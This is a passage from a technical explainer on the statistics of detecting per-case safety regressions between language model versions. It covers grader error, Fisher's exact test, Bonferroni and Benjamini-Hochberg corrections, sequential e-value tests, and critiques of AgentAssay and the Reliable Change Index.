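Correcting both versions with the old error rates makes the false regression slightly larger, because the formula divides the gap by 0.89.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that this can reverse a comparison. Fiedler compared two small open-weight models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology questions with known answers. Gemma was actually 4.8 points more accurate, but the raw labels from one grader, Mistral Large, put it 12.7 points behind. Applying the same correction to both models put it 33 points behind, with a confidence interval far from zero.

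The warning sign was Youden's J, which is s + c − 1. It equals 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that grades at random. J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but 0.09 on Gemma's. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model, along with the difference between the two, and making weaker claims when J is low or the difference is large.

Fiedler got better results from a method called PPI++, which starts from people's labels on each model's own answers and uses the grader only to refine them:

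estimate = rate in the human labels + λ × (grader's rate on the test answers − grader's rate on the human-labelled answers)

The method sets λ to reduce the variance, and λ shrinks towards zero when the grader is poor. On the biology questions it estimated Gemma's lead at 14.9 points, about three times the true lead. These figures measure accuracy on exam questions, and graders may do better or worse on refusals.

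### Regrading and reading the flips

An evaluator can remove most false reversals by saving every answer from both versions, shuffling them together, and grading them all again with one frozen grader. A frozen grader uses the same copy of the model, instructions and settings for every answer. An open-weight grader is safer for long-term use because the evaluator can keep a copy. Sunkavalli lost access to one commercial grader partway through the study when the provider restricted it as a legacy model.

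Grading each answer three times and taking the majority label removes most of the random errors. If each grading has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, a majority of three has a 0.03% chance, and the ten false regressions in the example of 1,000 safe cases fall to an average of 0.3. Repeated grading doesn't remove errors that the grader makes consistently. Sunkavalli found that it made essay scores more stable but not more accurate. In Zhou's tests, telling GPT-4o-mini to ignore tone and judge only the content made it much better at recognising harmful answers, but made no clear difference on refusals.

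People should then read both answers for every case that still flips, which is only 60 answers for 30 flips. The readers should not know which version wrote an answer or how the grader labelled it, because someone who expects the new version to be worse may judge its borderline answers more harshly. At least two people should read each answer independently, so that the evaluator can report how often they disagree. Zhou and colleagues took some of these precautions when they checked 100 flips and 45 other items. A second reader, who knew neither the hypothesis nor which items were flips, relabelled 40 of the 145 and almost always agreed with the first reader about harm.

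Reading only the flips would remove false reversals but would not find real ones that the grader missed. The readers should therefore also check a random sample of the cases that did not flip. If they read 200 of these 970 cases and find no reversals, the rate of missed reversals could still be as high as 1.5%, or about 15 cases.

A flip that remains after this process is a real difference between two answers, but it may still be sampling noise, so the evaluator needs more answers from both versions.

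## How many samples does it take to show that one case got worse?

When a case's verdict still differs between the two versions after careful grading, the evaluator needs to sample more answers from both. If the answers are independent, the number of unsafe ones from each version follows a binomial distribution. The evaluator wants to know whether the new version is more likely than the old one to give an unsafe answer.

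### Fisher's exact test by hand

Say the old version gives 0 unsafe answers out of 10 and the new one gives 4 out of 10. *Fisher's exact test* starts from the assumption that the update made no difference. In that case the 20 answers are interchangeable, and only luck determines which four of them are unsafe. The chance that all four come from the new version is

(10/20) × (9/19) × (8/18) × (7/17) = 0.043

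Suppose the old version gives no unsafe answers in 10 samples of a case, and the new version gives four in 10. A one-sided Fisher's exact test gives a *p-value* of 0.043. This is the chance of a result at least this lopsided if nothing changed, counting only results where the new version looks worse. Researchers conventionally call a p-value below 0.05 statistically significant, so four unsafe answers are enough here. With three, the p-value is 0.105, and with five, it is 0.016.

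If the old version also gave some unsafe answers, the evaluator has to add up several possibilities. With n answers per version and t unsafe answers in total, the chance that exactly k of them come from the new version is

P(k) = C(n, k) × C(n, t − k) / C(2n, t)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The p-value is the sum of P(k) from the observed k upwards. A result of 1/10 against 5/10 gives 0.070, so one unsafe answer from the old version is enough to make a gap of four answers non-significant.

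Ten answers per version are too few to detect many real changes. In an earlier example, an update raised the probability of an unsafe answer on one case from 0.05 to 0.40. With that many answers, a test would give a significant result only 43% of the time.

Ten safe answers in a row are also weak evidence that a case is safe. If the model answers a case unsafely with probability p, it gives ten safe answers in a row with probability (1 − p)¹⁰, which falls to 5% at p = 0.26. So seeing no unsafe answers in ten samples from the old version rules out, at 95% confidence, only unsafe probabilities above about 26%. Lowering that limit to 3% takes 100 safe answers with no unsafe ones, and lowering it to 1% takes about 300.

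The textbook formula for an error margin estimates the spread from the observed rate. If no sampled answer is unsafe, the estimated spread is zero and the interval runs from 0% to 0%, even though the true rate could be higher. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against using such intervals for small tests and recommends Bayesian intervals or frequentist ones better suited to small samples.

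Statistical significance also doesn't measure how much worse a case got. With 0/10 before the update and 4/10 after, the observed rise is 40 percentage points, but the true rise could be much smaller. The evaluator can call it a genuine reversal only if the entire confidence interval for the difference lies above the chosen minimum change.

### How many answers are enough?

Let p be the old unsafe probability and q the new one. A standard approximation for the number of answers needed from each version is

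n ≈ (z_α + z_β)² × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (q − p)²

where z_α and z_β come from the bell curve and depend on the false-alarm rate and the chance of detection that the evaluator wants. For a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detection, the first factor is (1.645 + 0.842)² = 6.18. A rise from 0.05 to 0.20 then needs 58 answers per version. Fisher's test needs closer to 70, because counts come in whole numbers and its real false-alarm rate is usually below the nominal 5%.

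The table gives rounded figures for Fisher's one-sided test with an 80% chance of detection. The last column uses the much stricter threshold needed to test 500 cases at once.

| Rise in unsafe probability | Answers per version, one case | Answers per version, 500 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 to 0.40 | 20 | 55 |
| 0.05 to 0.20 | 70 | 200 |
| 0.01 to 0.10 | 90 | 250 |
| 0.01 to 0.05 | 250 | 740 |
| 0.001 to 0.01 | 930 | 2,600 |

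Detecting a change in how often a rare failure occurs takes many samples, even when the relative change is large. In the last row, the update makes failure ten times as likely, and the evaluator still needs more than 900 answers from each version to have a good chance of noticing.

Published advice tends to suggest fewer runs. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends 20 to 50 for detecting regressions and 10 to 20 for checking safety constraints. Those numbers are enough to detect large jumps, but 20 runs with no unsafe response are still consistent with an unsafe probability of 14%.

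Larsen suggests at least three answers per prompt, because the majority label from three answers matched the 20-answer majority 95% of the time on Llama 3.1 8B. Three is a sensible minimum for labelling a prompt as mostly refused or mostly answered. It is far too few for comparing versions, since even the largest possible difference, 0/3 against 3/3, gives a p-value of exactly 0.05.

### Testing 500 cases at once

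If an evaluator runs 500 tests, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, and nothing has changed, about 25 cases will look significantly worse. With small samples the actual number is lower. At ten answers per version, Fisher's test flags an unchanged case with p = 0.5 about 2% of the time and one with p = 0.1 less than 0.5% of the time. It almost never flags a case that both versions nearly always refuse. Across 500 cases with the same mix as the earlier chance-floor example, the expected number of false alarms would be below one. But evaluators don't know the mix in advance, and the false-alarm rate rises as they collect more answers, so they need a rule that works for any mix.

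The simplest way to account for testing many cases is the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. For 500 cases, each p-value must be below 0.05 / 500 = 0.0001. This keeps the chance of any false alarm across the 500 cases to at most 5%, even when results on different cases are related.

A threshold this strict makes the test very insensitive. With ten answers per version and none unsafe under the old one, eight unsafe answers under the new version give a p-value of 0.00036, which is still too high. The new version would have to give at least nine unsafe answers for the test to flag a regression. If an update took a case from never unsafe to unsafe half the time, the test would catch it about once in 100 attempts.

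Holm's version of the correction is slightly less strict. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/500, the next with 0.05/499, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. The guarantee is the same, but with 500 cases the first few thresholds are almost identical, so it rarely helps.

The *Benjamini-Hochberg method* has a different aim. It limits the *false discovery rate*, the average share of flagged cases that are false alarms. The evaluator sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest rank k for which

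p-value at rank k ≤ (k / 500) × 0.05

and then flags all k cases up to that rank. A moderately small p-value can therefore count if enough other cases have p-values as small. The table shows how many are needed when the old version gave no unsafe answers.

| Unsafe answers, new version | p-value | Passes Bonferroni? | Cases this extreme needed for Benjamini-Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 10 | 0.043 | No | 434 |
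| 5 of 10 | 0.016 | No | 163 |
| 6 of 10 | 0.0054 | No | 55 |
| 7 of 10 | 0.0015 | No | 16 |
| 8 of 10 | 0.00036 | No | 4 |
| 9 of 10 | 0.00006 | Yes | 1 |

If 16 cases went from 0/10 to 7/10, Benjamini-Hochberg would flag all 16 and Bonferroni would flag none. On average, at most 5% of the flagged cases would be false alarms, which is less than one case in 16. This guarantee holds only if the tests are independent or related in certain ways. The 5% is an average over the whole list, so it doesn't mean that each flagged case has a 95% chance of being real.

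That makes Benjamini-Hochberg a reasonable way to produce a list for engineers to investigate. The stricter rule is more suitable for publicly announcing that an update broke a particular case. An evaluator can also reserve part of the error budget for a few critical cases, provided they choose those cases before seeing any results. If ten such cases share the full 5%, the threshold for each is 0.005, and a result of 0/10 against 7/10 meets it.

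Each case still needs many answers. Some methods try to use fewer by applying one pooled error figure to every case, which assumes that all cases are about equally noisy.

### Why the worst-looking cases improve on retest

If an evaluator ranks 500 cases by how much they seem to have worsened, the changes at the top of the list will be exaggerated. Suppose the probability of an unsafe answer is p = 0.2 for all 500 cases under both versions. Six or seven cases will show 0/10 unsafe answers under the old version and at least 4/10 under the new, an apparent rise of 40 percentage points or more. On a retest of those cases, both versions will average 2 unsafe answers out of 10. Statisticians call this *regression to the mean*, which is unrelated to regression in the software sense.

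Real changes that reach significance also tend to look larger than they are. Suppose a case's true rate rises by 15 points, from 0.05 to 0.20. If the old version scores 0/10, the new one has to score at least 4/10 for the difference to be significant, so any significant result will show a rise of at least 40 points.

*SOTA or Luck?* (2026) measures the same effect on leaderboards, which select models instead of cases. It splits a benchmark's tasks in half at random 200 times, picks the top-scoring model on one half, and scores that model again on the other. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, the top model's score fell by 1.96 percentage points on average. An evaluator who picks a handful of cases from 500, with ten answers each, should expect a much larger drop, because each case's score is far noisier than a model's score on 250 tasks.

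### Screen cheaply, then retest the suspects

A two-stage design reduces the number of samples needed and avoids exaggerating the regressions. In the first stage, the evaluator takes a few answers per case and uses a loose rule to flag possible regressions. In the second, they collect many fresh answers from both versions on the flagged cases only. The old version needs retesting too, since a case is often flagged partly because that version did well by chance in the first stage.

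The final test uses only the fresh answers. Luck in the first stage cannot affect them, so the evaluator needs to correct only for the number of suspect cases, not for all 500.

For example, the first stage could use ten answers per version for each case and pick every case where the new version gave at least two more unsafe answers than the old. With the same mix of cases as before, about 12 unchanged cases would be picked by chance. Suppose cases with real changes bring the total to 20. The second-stage threshold is then 0.05 / 20 = 0.0025, and about 140 fresh answers per version for each picked case give at least an 80% chance of confirming a rise from 0.05 to 0.20 in the rate of unsafe answers.

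| Design | Answers in total |
|---|---|
| 200 answers per version on all 500 cases | 200,000 |
| 10 per version on all cases, then 140 per version on 20 suspects | 15,600 |

The design that uses fewer samples misses more of the cases that got worse. A case that rises from 0.05 to 0.40 has an 88% chance of becoming a suspect, but one that rises to 0.20 has a 48% chance. After both stages, this design finds roughly two in five of the smaller rises.

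*Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (Broadwater and Broadwater, 2026) measured how many failing prompts go unnoticed when each prompt is tested only a few times. Qwen 2.5 7B answered 5,694 safety prompts five times each and gave no unsafe answer to 4,923 of them. When those 4,923 prompts were run 150 more times each, 790 (16%) produced at least one unsafe answer. The overall share of unsafe answers barely changed, from 7.50% to 7.54%, so five answers per prompt were enough to estimate the average but far too few to find every prompt that can fail. For the small Gemma model tested, 3.8% of the prompts that passed the first five attempts later failed. The study tested single model versions, not updates, and a human reader disagreed with the automatic grader on a fifth of the 200 answers checked.

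They also trained a program to rank the clean prompts by risk and so choose which to recheck, using the prompts' wording and meaning and the five-answer results. The riskiest tenth contained 25% of Qwen's hidden failures and 19% of Gemma's, compared with the 10% expected from random picking. Ranking prompts by their similarity to prompts that had already failed did nearly as well for Qwen. An evaluator comparing versions could likewise add prompts similar to each suspect prompt to the second stage, although nobody has shown that *changes* between versions cluster among similar prompts.

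*Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* (Brannath and Fischer, 2026) describes Fisher's product test, a method from clinical trials that uses the first-stage answers instead of discarding them. It multiplies the p-values from two independent stages and rejects "no change" if the product is small enough. For a single case and a 5% false-alarm rate, the limit is 0.0087. Results of 0/10 against 4/10 in the first stage and 0/10 against 3/10 in the second give 0.043 × 0.105 = 0.0046, which passes, although the second result alone would not.

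The product test is less attractive with 500 cases. It reuses the data used to pick the suspects, so the evaluator has to correct for all 500 cases, which lowers the limit on the product to about 0.000008. A suspect that showed 0/10 against 4/10 would then need a second-stage p-value below 0.0002, compared with 0.0025 using fresh answers alone. Combining the stages helps only for suspects with very strong first results. For example, after 0/10 against 8/10, a second-stage p-value of 0.02 is enough.

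### Stopping early without extra false alarms

An evaluator who runs Fisher's test repeatedly as answers come in, and stops as soon as the result is significant, is more likely to get a significant result by chance. *Where Did the Update Go?* (2026) simulated this problem for a related check, which certifies that an update changes behaviour outside its declared scope on at most 2% of inputs. Updates exactly at that limit should be certified no more than 5% of the time, but 33% were certified when the check was repeated every five samples. Two methods designed for repeated checks kept the rate to 3.3% and 0.05%.

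One family of such methods works like a bet. The evaluator starts with an imaginary 1 dollar and asks both versions for one answer per round. In every round they stake 80% of their money, at even odds, on the new version being the unsafe one:

- If only the new version's answer is unsafe, the money grows by a factor of 1.8.
- If only the old version's answer is unsafe, it shrinks to a fifth.
- If both answers get the same verdict, the stake comes back and nothing changes.

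If the new version is no worse than the old, losing rounds are at least as likely as winning ones, so the money does not grow on average. By Ville's inequality, the chance that it ever reaches 20 dollars is then at most 1 in 20. The evaluator can therefore check after every round, stop as soon as the money reaches 20 dollars, and still have a false-alarm rate of at most 5%. Six wins with no losses are enough, since 1.8⁶ ≈ 34.

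The money at any point is an *e-value*. *Hypothesis Testing with E-values* (Ramdas and Wang, 2025) defines an e-value as a non-negative statistic whose expected value is at most one if the null hypothesis is true. As long as the evaluator sets the stake before seeing the next answers, its size affects only the speed of the test. An evaluator who staked everything each time would reach 20 dollars after five straight wins but go bankrupt at the first loss.

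For a rise from 0.05 to 0.40, the 80% stake takes 17 to 20 rounds on average. A fixed test needs about 20 answers per version and still misses one such change in five, whereas the betting test eventually detects it if the evaluator keeps going. Testing 500 cases with a Bonferroni correction raises the target from 20 dollars to 10,000 and the average to between 53 and 56 rounds. More refined versions of the betting test exist for this kind of two-by-two comparison, such as the one in *Generic E-Variables for Exact Sequential k-Sample Tests that allow for Optional Stopping* (2021).

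*Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock et al., 2025) takes another approach, for comparing two robot controllers. The evaluator decides in advance on a maximum number of trials and how to divide the permitted false-alarm rate among the steps. A computer then calculates which results at each step are strong enough to stop the test. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the three sequential methods compared in the paper needed 33 to 36 trials per controller to distinguish success rates of 8% and 39%. They needed 225 to 417 to distinguish rates of 0% and 3%, and the paper's own method needed the fewest. When two controllers succeeded 68% and 76% of the time over 100 trials each, none of the methods gave a conclusive result, even at a 5% false-alarm rate.

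Sequential tests save the most samples when the change is large. However, an evaluator who stops when the new version looks bad will tend to overestimate how bad it is. *Exact Anytime-valid Confidence Intervals for Contingency Tables and Beyond* (2022) provides confidence intervals for the difference between two groups, and these stay valid however the evaluator decides to stop. A fresh batch of answers, sampled after the test stops, would also give a fair estimate.

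### AgentAssay's three verdicts

Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, builds several of these ideas into a free tool for testing AI agents, which are language models that use software tools to carry out tasks. Published in March 2026, it runs each scenario repeatedly and returns one of three verdicts. To compare versions, the user chooses a false-alarm rate, a chance of detection, and a minimum effect size δ, the smallest drop in the pass rate that matters. The rules are:

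- *Fail*: the new version is significantly worse, and the observed drop is at least δ.
- *Pass*: the difference is not significant, and the test had enough trials to have a good chance of detecting a drop of δ.
- *Inconclusive*: anything else.

The third verdict improves on ordinary software tests, which have to pass or fail, because it stops a user from treating five runs without a failure as a pass. The minimum effect size is also useful, because with thousands of trials even a trivial drop becomes statistically significant. The tool applies Holm's correction when it tests a suite of scenarios.

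But requiring a minimum effect size, δ, makes real drops harder to detect than the stated guarantee implies. If the true drop is exactly δ, the observed drop will be below δ about half the time by chance, which rules out a *fail* verdict. Bhardwaj's proof includes this one-half chance of meeting the condition, yet concludes that the chance of a *fail* verdict is still 90%. That is impossible because a *fail* verdict requires both this condition and another, so its chance can't exceed about one half. A user who wants to catch 10-point drops reliably needs to set δ well below 10 points.

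AgentAssay's reported 78% reduction in trials comes from experiments in which every trial passed, so there was no drop in the pass rate to find. AgentAssay can use Wald's *sequential probability ratio test*, which compares how well two fixed pass rates, one acceptable and one too low, explain the results so far, and stops when one is clearly ahead. In Bhardwaj's experiments, with four models and three kinds of office and coding task, the test always stopped after 22 trials instead of a fixed 100, because that is how many consecutive passes it needs to accept the higher rate. For an agent that passes 90% of the time, Bhardwaj calculates an average of 52 trials.

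This sequential test also treats the old version's pass rate as known, which understates how many trials are needed. Bhardwaj recommends a cap of 30 trials for routine checks and considers it adequate for drops of 15 percentage points or more. If the old rate were known to be 95%, 30 trials would detect a drop to 80% about 75% of the time. Fisher's test detects the same drop only 36% of the time when both rates have to be estimated from 30 trials each.

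Two larger claims have little bearing on regressions. The reported saving of 100% comes from analysing stored records of earlier runs, and Bhardwaj acknowledges that a new version has none. The tool also compares "fingerprints" of behaviour, such as which tools an agent uses and how long its answers are. Bhardwaj reports that this had 86% power where pass/fail testing had none. But experiments with deliberately introduced regressions were still in preparation, so the 86% is not a rate of detecting known faults. A change in answer length may also have nothing to do with safety.

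### Does a pass show that nothing got worse?

AgentAssay's rule for comparing versions gives a *pass* when enough trials have been run and no significant difference was found. Requiring enough trials makes this better than relying on a non-significant result alone, but the rule doesn't account for the size of the observed drop.

Suppose a user sets δ at 10 points and expects the old version to pass 95% of the time. The tool's formula gives 150 trials per version. Suppose the old version then gives 7 unsafe answers and the new one gives 15. Fisher's test gives a p-value of about 0.06, which is not significant, so the tool's verdict is *pass*. But unsafe answers have more than doubled, and the 95% upper limit on the increase is just over 10 points, so the results don't exclude the 10-point increase the user wanted to rule out.

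The planned chance of detecting a regression also depends on a guess about the pass rates. If the old version is less reliable than expected, the test needs more trials than the user planned. One example in the paper understates the number of trials needed, giving 109 for an agent with a 90% pass rate when the formula it cites gives 190.

A *pass* should instead require evidence that any deterioration is smaller than the chosen limit, as in a non-inferiority test. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (Zhou, Xie and Liu, 2026) applies this type of rule to the change in a version's overall accuracy. A change counts as negligible only after the test has rejected both a gain and a loss as large as the tolerance. Under that rule, 7 unsafe answers against 15 would be inconclusive, and the evaluator would have to keep sampling.

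## What does the Reliable Change Index show, and can it be trusted?

The Reliable Change Index needs fewer answers per case than testing each case separately, because it uses all the cases together to estimate the noise. Psychologists developed it to judge whether a patient has really changed during therapy. Cacioli applied it to language models, using ten answers per question from each version.

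### The index in psychotherapy

A patient who fills in the same questionnaire twice will usually get slightly different scores, even if nothing has changed. Jacobson and Truax (1991), in *Clinical Significance*, therefore divide the change in a patient's score by the change that measurement error alone would typically produce. They calculate this typical change from the standard deviation s of the scores across patients and the questionnaire's *reliability* r, which is 0 if the scores are pure noise and 1 if they contain no noise.

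- Error of one score: SEM = s × √(1 − r)
- Error of a difference between two scores: S_diff = √(2 × SEM²)
- Reliable Change Index: RCI = (score after − score before) / S_diff

If the patient has not changed and the errors follow a bell curve, the index falls outside ±1.96 about 5% of the time. In Jacobson and Truax's example, the standard deviation (s) is 7.5 and the reliability (r) is 0.80, so the standard error is 3.35 for one score and 4.74 for the difference between two scores. A patient who goes from 32.5 to 47.5 has an index of 15 / 4.74 = 3.16, which is above 1.96 and so counts as a reliable change.

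Jacobson and Truax ask separately whether the patient has recovered. In the example, patients average 40 and healthy people 60, so one possible cut-off is 50, and this patient is still below it. Safety tests also need to distinguish improving from being safe, because a case whose unsafe probability falls from 0.9 to 0.4 has improved a lot but is still unsafe.

### From patients to test questions

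Cacioli treats each question as a patient whose score is the share of its ten answers that are correct. To estimate reliability, Cacioli randomly splits each question's ten answers into two groups of five, correlates the two sets of scores across questions, and adjusts the result for the full ten answers. The median reliability over 1,000 such splits was 0.973 for Llama 3 and 0.966 for Llama 3.1.

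Each version has its own error, so the formula for a difference becomes

S_diff = √(SEM_old² + SEM_new²)

For the Llama pair, the errors are 0.058 and 0.062, which gives an S_diff of 0.085. If Llama 3 answers a question correctly 8 times out of 10 and Llama 3.1 answers it correctly 5 times, the index is (0.5 − 0.8) / 0.085 = −3.5, so Llama 3.1 counts as reliably worse on that question. Any difference above 1.96 × 0.085 = 0.167 counts as reliable. Scores come in steps of 0.1, so the smallest reliable difference is 0.2.

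### Gains and losses in two updates

The study used 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions, 500 each from physics, law, psychology and economics. Besides the Llama pair, Cacioli compared Qwen 2.5 7B with Qwen3 8B, with its reasoning mode off. All four models are small, and Cacioli ran compressed copies at a temperature of 0.7. The study measured whether answers were correct, not whether they were safe.

More than half the questions could not show any change, because both versions got them right every time or wrong every time. Cacioli excluded these from the main classification.

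| | Llama 3 to 3.1 | Qwen 2.5 to 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Change in accuracy (points) | +1.6 | +2.8 |
| Questions excluded | 1,048 | 1,348 |
| Questions left | 952 | 652 |
| Reliably improved | 33.7% | 46.9% |
| Reliably deteriorated | 28.4% | 39.0% |
| No reliable change | 37.9% | 14.1% |
| Average size of change, either direction | 0.31 | 0.67 |

The losses clustered by subject. Llama 3.1 improved in economics, law and psychology but got worse in physics, where 0.66 questions improved for each one that deteriorated. Qwen3 improved in physics but got worse in law, where the ratio was 0.80. Someone who chose Qwen3 for legal questions because of its higher average would have got a model that was worse at them than its predecessor.

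Results tended to improve on questions the old version usually got wrong and worsen on those it usually got right. Regression to the mean explains part of this, as Cacioli acknowledges, but it cannot easily explain why one model family got worse at physics and the other at law. Noise probably doesn't explain the reversals either, because random errors fall equally in both directions and would pull the ratios towards 1.

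### One error figure for every question

The index uses the same S_diff for every question in a pair, but sampling noise differs greatly between questions. If a question has the same probability p of a correct answer under both versions, the difference between two ten-answer scores has a standard deviation of

√(2p(1 − p) / 10)

At p = 0.5, the standard error of the difference is 0.22, so a difference would have to exceed 0.44 to be unusual at the 5% level. But the index flags a difference of 0.2, which an unchanged question at p = 0.5 reaches about half the time. The table also gives the rates for flagging only differences of 0.3 or more.

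| p under both versions | Difference needed at the 5% level | Flagged if 0.2 is enough | Flagged if 0.3 is needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.09 | 1% | Under 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 0.26 | 24% | 6% |
| 0.3 | 0.40 | 46% | 22% |
| 0.5 | 0.44 | 50% | 26% |

These figures assume independent answers. Cacioli used the same ten seeds for both versions of a question, which may make the results for unchanged questions agree somewhat more often. Even so, the fall from 8 correct answers to 5 is weak evidence. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 0.17, although the index puts the fall far beyond the threshold.

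The threshold is low because most of the questions are stable. Llama 3 got 906 of the 2,000 wrong every time and 524 right every time. These questions show almost no noise, so they lower the average error, which the index then applies to the questions where the answers vary most.

Safety tests have the same problem, since models refuse most harmful prompts nearly every time. In the earlier hypothetical test of 1,000 unchanged cases, 150 were unstable. With ten answers per version, the index would wrongly flag about 50 cases, half as worse and half as better. That is the intended 5% of the test, but nearly all the flags would fall on the unstable cases, and one in three of those would be flagged. Fisher's test would wrongly list only one or two cases as worse.

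Ferrer-Urbina, Pardo and colleagues (2023), in *Comparison of false positive and false negative rates of two indices*, simulated patients who had not changed. In samples of 25, the Reliable Change Index flagged between 11% and 30% of them as changed. The cut-off should have flagged 5% by the researchers' account, or 10% if changes in both directions count. They suggest that part of the excess arises because psychologists usually measure reliability by checking whether the items in one sitting agree. This misses variation between sittings, so it underestimates the error. An evaluator who collects all ten answers from a hosted model in one afternoon could also underestimate the error, because the service may behave differently the next day.

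McAleavey (2024), in *When (not) to rely on the r*…, argues nearly the opposite, that the index misses many real changes. A single threshold can have both faults if it is too low for noisy measurements and too high for steady ones. McAleavey's deeper objection is that two noisy observations are too few to estimate both a change and its error. Cacioli's design avoids this problem because ten answers per version are enough to roughly estimate each question's noise, but the index does not use that information.

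### Two counts and a permutation check

The paper gives two different totals of reliably changed questions for the Llama pair. The percentages in the main classification imply 591 out of 952, but the total is 426 elsewhere, including in the percentage for the full benchmark (21.3% of 2,000). The Qwen total is 560 throughout.

Two versions of the error figure would explain this. The published error for Llama 3 implies a standard deviation of about 0.35 across questions. With so many questions always right or always wrong, the standard deviation across all 2,000 must be at least 0.40. So Cacioli probably took the standard deviation from the 952 remaining questions and the reliability from the full set. Taking both from the full set raises the threshold from 0.167 to about 0.21, so a difference of 0.2 no longer counts. The count of 591 fits a cut-off of 0.2, and 426 fits a cut-off of 0.3. For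 Qwen, the same correction raises the threshold only from 0.107 to about 0.12, so differences of 0.2 still count and the total doesn't change. Taking both figures from the 952 questions would be more consistent with how the index uses them and put the Llama threshold at about 0.3.

The discrepancy affects Cacioli's check against chance. Cacioli shuffled the version labels 1,000 times, recounted the changes in each direction, and set an upper limit for each direction that only 5% of shuffles exceeded.

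| | Improved | Deteriorated | Limit from shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 321 | 270 | 229 |
| Qwen | 306 | 254 | 299 |

Cacioli concludes that three of the four counts exceed chance and that the Qwen deteriorations do not. But the limits are almost exactly what you would get by tossing a coin to decide the direction of each of the 426 Llama changes and 560 Qwen changes. Shuffling would have this effect if it swapped a question's ten old answers, as a block, with its ten new ones. A fall from 0.8 to 0.5 would become a rise from 0.5 to 0.8, and the question would still count as changed.

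The check therefore tests whether one direction outnumbers the other, not whether the changes exceed sampling noise. The Qwen counts total 560, so they could not both exceed 299, and the result for deteriorations is not evidence that they are noise. Both Llama counts exceed 229 only because they come from the larger total of 591. The limit for that total would be about 315, which the improvements barely exceed and the deteriorations do not.

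A better check would be to pool the 20 answers to each question and split them randomly into two groups of ten. This would show how many questions the index flags when the versions are identical.

Cacioli also compared the index with single greedy answers for the Llama pair. Of the 329 questions whose greedy verdict flipped, 83 (25%) showed no reliable change. Of the 425 questions with a reliable change, 179 (42%) showed no greedy flip. Cacioli describes the 25% as the share of unchanged questions that greedy testing falsely flags, but it is the share of greedy flips that were false. Those 83 questions are about 5% of the unchanged questions.

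Both percentages also assume the index is correct. Some of the 179 "missed" changes are probably noise that the index misclassified as change. Xu and Wu's comparison of GPT versions, with 50 answers per version, is stronger evidence that comparing single answers misses real changes.

### What survives the criticism

The main finding, that large gains and losses lie behind a small change in the average, holds up. The 952 Llama questions changed by an average of 0.31, so the average squared change was at least 0.31² = 0.096. Sampling noise would produce about 0.024, judging by how much each version's own answers varied. Noise therefore accounts for at most a quarter of the squared change for Llama, and the same calculation gives about 3% for Qwen. However, the index cannot reliably distinguish real moderate changes on individual questions from noise.

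Cacioli anticipates the objection to using one error figure for all questions. A planned second analysis, which used separate figures for questions of different difficulty, flagged even more changes as reliable, and Cacioli takes this to mean that the single figure is conservative. The extra flags support that conclusion only if they are real, and the analysis cannot show that they are. Separate figures could lower the threshold for easy and hard questions, where noise is small, without making the flags on questions of medium difficulty any more trustworthy.

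The paper also fairly describes the index as a simple approximation that is good enough to reveal changes in both directions. Its advice that three answers per question are enough is harder to defend for single cases. Three answers give a reliability of about 0.90, but this mostly reflects how much the questions differ from one another. Even if a question were flagged only when its number of correct answers out of three changed by at least two, an unchanged question with a 50% chance of a correct answer would be flagged 22% of the time.

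### Pooling information across cases

Cacioli names a better option, a beta-binomial or hierarchical Bayesian model. A Bayesian analysis starts with a *prior*, a probability distribution that describes what values of p are plausible before seeing a case's answers. The answers turn it into a *posterior*, which describes what is plausible afterwards. A convenient prior for a probability is the *beta distribution*, with two parameters a and b. After x unsafe answers out of n, the average of the posterior is

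(a + x) / (a + b + n)

The prior acts like a + b earlier answers, of which a were unsafe.

Kher, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, give every prompt its own posterior in this way. They ran GPT-4o mini repeatedly on 100 harmful prompts and found a 90% probability that the model refuses at least one of them less than 2% of the time. They treat the prompts as independent, so results from one prompt don't affect the estimate for another, and they leave pooling across prompts to future work.

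A *hierarchical* model estimates a and b from all the cases together. Suppose the estimates are a = 0.2 and b = 3.8, which means an average unsafe probability of 5%. A case with 4 unsafe answers out of 10 then gets an estimate of 4.2 / 14 = 30% instead of 40%, and a case with none gets 1.4% instead of zero. This adjustment, called *partial pooling*, has less effect when there are more answers per case, so 40 unsafe answers out of 100 give an estimate of 39%. Unlike the index, the model also accounts for the greater noise in cases near p = 0.5.

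Fitting such a model to each version separately is not enough to detect regressions, because it ignores that most cases probably change little. Suppose a case goes from 0/10 unsafe answers to 4/10. If the evaluator gives each version its own uniform prior, which treats all rates of unsafe answers as equally plausible, the calculated probability that the case got worse is 98%.

Now suppose the case belongs to a test of 1,000 cases. Under both versions, 100 of them have a 0.1 chance of an unsafe answer and 50 have a 0.5 chance. The old version almost never answers the rest unsafely, but the update has raised the chance to 0.4 for 20 of them. On average, five of those 20 cases would show 0/10 unsafe answers before the update and 4/10 after it, as would 0.4 unchanged cases. A case with that result therefore has a 5 / 5.4 = 93% chance of being a real regression. If the update had raised the chance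 for only two cases, that figure would be about 55%. The probability that a given result is a real regression therefore depends on how many other cases changed.

In practice the evaluator doesn't know how many cases changed, so the model has to estimate that too. One way is to work with log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), and write the new version's value for case i as

new log-odds = old log-odds + μ + d_i

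where μ is the shift common to all cases and d_i is the extra change on this one. The model estimates from the whole test how widely the d_i vary. If the differences between versions look like sampling noise, it pulls every d_i towards zero. For each case, the evaluator can then report the probability that p rose by more than a chosen amount, which matches the definition of a genuine reversal. Adding up the chances that each listed case did *not* get worse also gives the expected number of false alarms on the list.

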